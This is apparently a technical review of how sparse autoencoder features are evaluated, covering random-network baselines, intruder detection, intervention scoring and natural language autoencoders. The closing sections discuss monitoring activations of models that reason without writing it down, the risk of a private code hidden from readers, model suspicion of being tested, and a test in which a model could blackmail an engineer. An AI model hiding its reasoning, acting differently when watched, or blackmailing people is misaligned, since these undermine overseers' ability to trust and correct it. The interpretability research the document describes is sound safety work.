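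The human ratings favoured the trained model partly because the rubric gives points for the tokens a feature promotes, which are arbitrary in a shuffled model. Claude's test of whether an explanation predicts the promoted tokens also separated the models, with a median score of 0.74 for the trained model and 0.50, which is chance, for the shuffled one. SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, so the match between explanations and effects must come from the trained model itself.

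### Random models with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a re-randomised model, with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix;
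- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with noise as input, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding.

The last version is a control in which a word such as "cat" enters the model as different numbers each time. Features therefore can't have a stable connection with words, so scores should be close to what guessing would produce.

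The team sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations of them, then score those explanations by fuzzing and detection. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave a similar result. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

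Heap and colleagues also report the fuzzing AUROC of two randomly chosen features from each of eight layers of the largest model. The table averages these scores separately over the earlier layers (0 to 12) and the later ones (16 to 28), so each figure covers eight features. Entropy measures how many different tokens a feature responds to.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUROC, earlier | AUROC, later | Entropy, earlier | Entropy, later |
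|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised completely | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise as input | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all 16 features, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random ones average between 0.84 and 0.87. The trained model scores higher in the earlier layers and lower in the later ones, but with eight features per figure, these gaps could be partly due to chance.

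The similarity doesn't seem to come from poorly trained SAEs. Training on ten times as much text gave similar results on the two models where the team tried it. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse, but its interpretability scores hardly changed. The scores do reflect some flaws, though, since SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored lower, especially in later layers.

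Scores rise with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have bigger dictionaries, whose features are more specific and easier to classify. But scores on Pythia-160M stayed about the same when they varied the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the layer's width, which is evidence against this explanation.

They also write that automated scores effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer models in the work by Bricken and colleagues. That is true of the test on promoted tokens, but on the simulation test it is true only of features that respond to more than one token, since the overall median was higher for the shuffled model. The two studies therefore agree more than it first appears.

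### How many tokens does a feature respond to?

To compare the complexity of features, Heap and colleagues took the top examples of each one and calculated what share of its total activation falls on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share for token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy is zero if all of a feature's activation falls on one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, a feature with three quarters of its activation on "black" and a quarter on "dark" has an entropy of 0.56, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Heap and colleagues print no value above 0.74 for a single feature, even for the noise control, so they probably rescaled the measure.

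Unlike the scores, entropy distinguishes the trained model from the random ones. It rises from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stays low in the random models. Among the printed features from later layers, the lowest entropy for the trained model is 0.41 and the highest for any random model is 0.16.

A typical feature from a random model is active on the word "vegetables", with an entropy of zero and an AUROC of 0.96. A feature from layer 20 of the trained model has an entropy of 0.64 and still gets 0.90. Its explanation is about parts of surnames, and its examples include Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. (All five examples mention film actresses, so the explanation may be too broad.)

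Entropy and score together are more informative than either alone. In the random models, features that respond to more tokens tend to score worse. This trend is weaker in the trained model, where some features have both high entropy and high scores. Nine of the trained model's printed features have an entropy above 0.4, and their average score is 0.80. No printed feature of a random model has an entropy that high, and the two that come closest score 0.66 and 0.62.

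The noise control also has high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. A feature can also have low entropy without being simple. Bricken and colleagues found features for "the" in mathematical writing, which depend on context but would have an entropy near zero. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness.

### Why would a random network have interpretable features?

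Language is sparse in the sense that any particular word or topic is absent from most text. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and D holds one direction for each. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. If one entry of z is nonzero only for "vegetables", an SAE trained on the output can still find a feature that is active only on that word. The language model doesn't need to have learned anything, as long as the same word always enters in the same form.

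Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplications, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and trained SAEs on the outputs. Sparse structure seemed to survive, but the outputs also looked fairly sparse when the input was plain noise, so random networks may create some of this structure themselves. The team leaves open whether preserving or creating sparse structure matters more in language models. Preserving word identity is probably more important for the interpretability scores, because an explainer would have nothing to describe if sparse activity had no connection to the text.

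Results may differ for board games. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are. If so, a random baseline's score depends on the data as well as the scoring method.

An explanation of a random model's feature can be accurate but odd. One that begins "A set of nouns including core, literature, meals, and fog" scores 0.915. A scorer can easily apply such a list, although nobody would say that the feature represents a concept. Other explanations don't fit the printed examples. A feature with an AUROC of 0.946 is supposedly about polite expressions of gratitude, but its examples contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The explainer probably read more examples than the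 five on the page, so the feature may also respond to thanks. If it doesn't, the fuzzing test gave a wrong explanation a high score.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

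- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change;
- a frozen encoder, with random weights that largely fix when each feature is active, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, with directions that can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

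Most experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o mini explained 200 random features per SAE, then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts for each feature. With the BatchTopK design, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

The table compares the same design on three other measures, with results averaged over three training runs. Probing tests how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or topic. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature activations can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

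| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract reports that the baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs each, a gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two SAEs are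 equal.

The editing score is also not always sensitive enough to reveal a difference. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE with the same design.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within any feature's permitted range, but features can still learn a good deal without an exact match. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728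 to 0.681. They don't report interpretability scores for that stricter limit.

For interpretability, which part of the SAE is random matters most. The score depends on when a feature is active, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still learns when to activate its features. Chanin's SAE with shuffled directions kept its score for the same reason. An SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairest random baseline for this score, and it did much worse than the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

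Even so, 30% of 73,728 is about 22,000 features, more than enough to fill a paper with convincing examples. Korznikov and colleagues print some of the best features from their restricted SAEs, including one for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". These features are computed from the activations of a trained model, which may place similar texts close together, so a random direction can pick out a coherent group of texts, as it did in BERT. A good score for such a feature may reflect something the language model learned, even though the SAE didn't learn to detect it.

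Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the version where some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. The experiment did not include interpretability scores, so it is stronger evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction than against those scores. The team says it is criticizing evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs, and recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design.

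### Are the scores too weak, or are the explanations true?

One reading of these results is that the scores are too weak to show that an SAE has found what a model learned. Researchers use them as evidence of this, but a model that learned nothing can score equally well. On this reading, an average of 0.85 is not evidence of learned computation. A clear lead over a random baseline would be some evidence, if the baseline randomises what the score depends on.

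The other reading is that the scores are right. If a feature is active on "vegetables" and nothing else, then "the word 'vegetables'" is a true explanation, and a test that gave it a low score would be faulty. Heap and colleagues note that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. On this reading, subject to the problems with vague explanations and with cues in the test items, a high score can show that a description predicts a feature's activity on the kind of text tested, but not that the feature is abstract or that training produced it.

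The second reading describes what the scores measure more accurately, but the first better describes how researchers use them. Whether a random network would have had the same feature doesn't matter to someone who wants a label to search by. It matters a great deal when choosing between SAEs, because a dictionary with more single-token features can get a higher average score, even though those features reveal little beyond a list of the model's tokens.

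Reporting average scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features would make them more useful for both purposes. A high score for a feature that responds to many different tokens is better evidence of learning, because the random models seem to have few such features. But it still wouldn't show that the model uses the feature. In the shuffled one-layer model, "the token 'file'" could perfectly explain when a feature is active even if the feature's effect on the next word was arbitrary.

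## Which other tests can check what a feature means?

Researchers can evaluate a feature directly, without using a description of it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who also worked on EleutherAI's scoring methods, do this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, lists the paper as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which texts activate it, even if no short phrase describes it.

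### Finding the intruder

Their main test is intruder detection. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the intruder. Four passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. The software picks a decile of activation strength at random and draws all four activating passages from it, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

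Paulo and Belrose tried this on 56 features from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People usually scored higher than the language models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. Llama 3.1 8B performed poorly, finding only 27% of the intruders. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores, compared with 0.77 for the 70B version.

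The authors served as the human judges and usually judged only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. If someone's true accuracy on a feature is 65%, their result from 15 sets will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. A correlation of 0.85 is high given that much noise. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people agreed with each other at 0.87, while Claude agreed with one at 0.86 and with the other at 0.69.

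The highest earlier correlation between an automated score and human ratings was 0.69, for fuzzing. Agreement is higher here, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. People and Claude did the same task here, which was not the case for fuzzing, and this may explain some of the difference.

Intruder detection removes the problem of vague or badly worded explanations, but it only tests whether passages look alike, so a feature can pass without having a single meaning. Suppose a feature responds equally often to Korean text and to academic citations, and the judge recognises both themes perfectly. Each set contains four activating passages and one intruder. In half of the sets, three activating passages will share one theme and the fourth will have the other, so the judge has to guess whether the fourth passage or the intruder is the odd one out. In the other half, the intruder is the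 only passage that doesn't share a theme with another. The judge would be right 75% of the time, which is better than the human average for real features.

A feature could also mean different things when strongly and weakly active. The standard test would miss this, because each set contains passages from only one decile. Paulo and Belrose tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If a feature only signalled whether a single concept was present, the judge should do no better than guessing. With four of the strongest passages and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. They conclude that most features can't both be simple on-off signals and have only one meaning.

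When the four passages were weak and the odd one was strong, Llama was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. The strong passage was probably the clearest example of whatever the five had in common, so Llama picked one of the weak ones.

The judge also still sees marked tokens. In the activating passages, the marks show where the feature is active, while in the intruder they fall on random tokens. The intruder gets the average number of marks in the activating passages, rounded down, but Chen's work on fuzzing showed that matching the average is not enough to remove cues. If the feature is normally active on several tokens in a row, scattered marks could give away the intruder. Testing a rule that uses only the marks would show how serious this problem is.

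The features of a language model with random weights might also do well on intruder detection, since many of them respond to a single word. If four passages have "vegetables" marked, the intruder is easy to spot. Intruder detection also doesn't produce a label, so it can't help anyone search for a feature.

Paulo and Belrose also tested example embedding scoring, which takes less compute. A model with only 22 million parameters turns each passage into a list of numbers. The method then checks whether an activating passage is closer, on average, to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether a non-activating passage is closer to other non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder task, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose suspect that such a small model represents the passage as a whole without capturing what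 the marks mean.

### Changing the feature and reading what the model writes

None of these tests shows what a feature does. Intervention scoring, one of the methods that Paulo and colleagues introduced, changes the feature while the model is writing and asks whether an explanation fits the result. For each prompt, the model writes one text normally and one with the feature changed. A scorer then calculates how probable the explanation is after each text:

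score = average of [ log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | normal text) ]

Suppose the explanation is "words about reputation". On one prompt, the scorer finds this explanation 20 times as probable after the changed text as after the normal text, which contributes log 20, or about 3.0. On a second prompt, the explanation is equally probable after both texts, which contributes 0. The score is the average over the two prompts, 1.5.

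A strong enough change to almost any feature can make its meaning look clear, because the change can force the model to repeat the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only under changes of equal strength, measured by how far each change moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values.

The reputation example is based on a real feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Raising its activation makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation. That could happen in a restaurant review, a court report or gossip, so the contexts may have little else in common.

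Conversely, a feature may respond to only one word but have an effect that depends on what later layers do with that information. SAE training optimizes the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct activations, but it doesn't require that a feature's inputs and effects both have short English descriptions.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have somewhat clearer effects. But the two scores used different explanations, one written from the texts that activate a feature and the other from its effects, so the result doesn't show that a good description of a feature's inputs predicts its effects poorly. Huang and colleagues' swapping experiments on neurons are better evidence on that question.

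Features from the trained SAE had clearly higher intervention scores than those from an SAE with random weights, especially when the intervention was strong. Real explanations also scored higher than ones assigned to the wrong features. This is encouraging because fuzzing and detection scores poorly distinguished trained language models from random ones. But the intervention scores compared two SAEs for the same trained model, which is a different and possibly easier test.

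According to Paulo and Belrose, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) also describe a feature by its effect on the model's output, and score the descriptions by how well they predict the effects of steering. Such output-centred descriptions could be more useful than ordinary labels for steering a model, because they describe the effect that steering will have.

The main weakness of correlational scores is that they would stay the same even if the feature had no effect. Intervention scoring removes this weakness, but it still depends on an explainer, a scorer and a choice of prompts. A feature that matters only in computer code may appear to do nothing if none of the prompts involve code. Pushing a feature far beyond its usual activation may also produce effects that never occur in normal use.

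### Letting an investigator experiment

A person trying to understand a feature would usually combine these methods by reading examples, guessing a meaning, writing new texts to test the guess and trying some steering. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an AI agent that works this way. They built it after checking explanations that EleutherAI's delphi software had produced for the first 50 features of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

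The researchers judged that 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one of their five criteria, which cover accuracy, scope, readability and effects on the output. Seven got the feature's range wrong, and another seven described a feature's inputs when its effect on the output explained it better. Two were false, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were unclear or too long. One of these used 89 words, while the researchers' own version used 14.

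The agent can sample examples from the whole activation range, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model and score its own explanations. Its most useful tool tests a hypothesis on new sentences. One feature seemed to respond to "video", but sentences the agent wrote about music videos did not activate it, so the agent concluded that the feature is about recorded evidence. Such tests can reveal that an explanation is too broad, which random texts rarely do. The agent costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, at least 1,900 times as much as the explanations by Paulo and colleagues.

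Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent with delphi and with human experts, who could use Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automatic explanations and did the scoring. The table gives the average scores on 27 features.

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
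| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary reports 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. That exaggerates the gap, because 58% is the experts' detection score and the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts' average was 68%. They were less than two points behind on embedding scoring, so nearly all of their deficit comes from the two tasks in which a language model has to apply the explanation.

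Parkhamchuk and Payne see the result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. If many features have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence, better investigation can't raise the scores much. Some of their data fits this. The best of the three explanations averaged 92% for the five features whose activation was most concentrated on a single token, compared with 77% for the five most diffuse features.

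But a ceiling can't explain why the experts did so badly, because other explanations of the same features scored more than 20 points higher on detection. The similar results for the agent and delphi also aren't strong evidence of a ceiling, because Parkhamchuk and Payne report that as they revised the agent's instructions, it drifted towards delphi's style, which scored higher. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both, although picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the result even if the explanations were no better.

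One feature is good evidence that the scorer was at fault. Delphi explained it as "The phrase 'so far'" and got 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and got 59%. Any passage that fits delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both literally would accept at least the same activating passages with the expert's. The expert's score could then be lower only if the scorer wrongly accepted more non-activating passages, and few of those are likely to contain "thus far" or "to date". Most of the 38-point gap must therefore come from how Haiku handled the expert's longer explanation, which describes individual tokens, while the task is to judge whole passages.

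A correct explanation can also score low on detection if it describes what a feature does rather than which inputs activate it. An expert's explanation that a feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications" scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. Intervention scoring would be a fairer test of the expert's explanation.

The incentives affected the agent too. It rarely used its steering tool, because knowing a feature's effects didn't raise its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation for a gain of about 2%.

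The claim that the experts' explanations were better also needs an independent check, because the experts wrote them to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria and the post reports no blinded comparison. Human authorship doesn't in itself lower scores, since people's explanations scored about as well as Llama 70B's in experiments by Paulo and colleagues. The qualifications and remarks about effects are more likely to be the problem. Having people do the detection task with both sets of explanations would help settle this. If they did better with the experts' explanations, the automated scorer would be at fault.

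### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to break models down completely into parts such as features. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors need to inspect their activations directly. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

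*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't use a dictionary of features. One copy of the language model receives the whole list of activations at one token and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list closely matches the original. Anthropic's less technical account, *Natural language autoencoders*, points out that nobody knows what the activations really encode, so the team judges a description by how well the second copy can rebuild the activations from it.

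The rebuilt lists explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations, but the two copies could develop a private code in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

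The descriptions still contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. False claims about a related subject helped the reconstruction more than false claims about an unrelated one, so a false claim can still improve the reconstruction if its subject is close to the right one.

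The team also used tests with known answers. On one classification task, accuracy with the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% during training, although the variance explained typically doubles. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee much more useful descriptions. However, the task may have been noisy, or that layer may not have contained the missing information. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, similarly test whether a simpler tool, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, reveals the intermediate values that the model uses in its reasoning.

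Editing a description gives a causal test, much like intervention scoring. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, the model was told that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This result is hard to explain as the edit simply promoting a word from the edited text, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give.

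Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. The tool sometimes reports that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when the model hasn't written anything to say so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it stronger or weaker. The tool reported suspicion more often on test transcripts than on ordinary use, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic generally made these reports less common. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing also moved the reports in the expected direction.

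These results support comparisons between conditions better than they support any single report. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool reported suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. The team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement showed no sign of suspicion.
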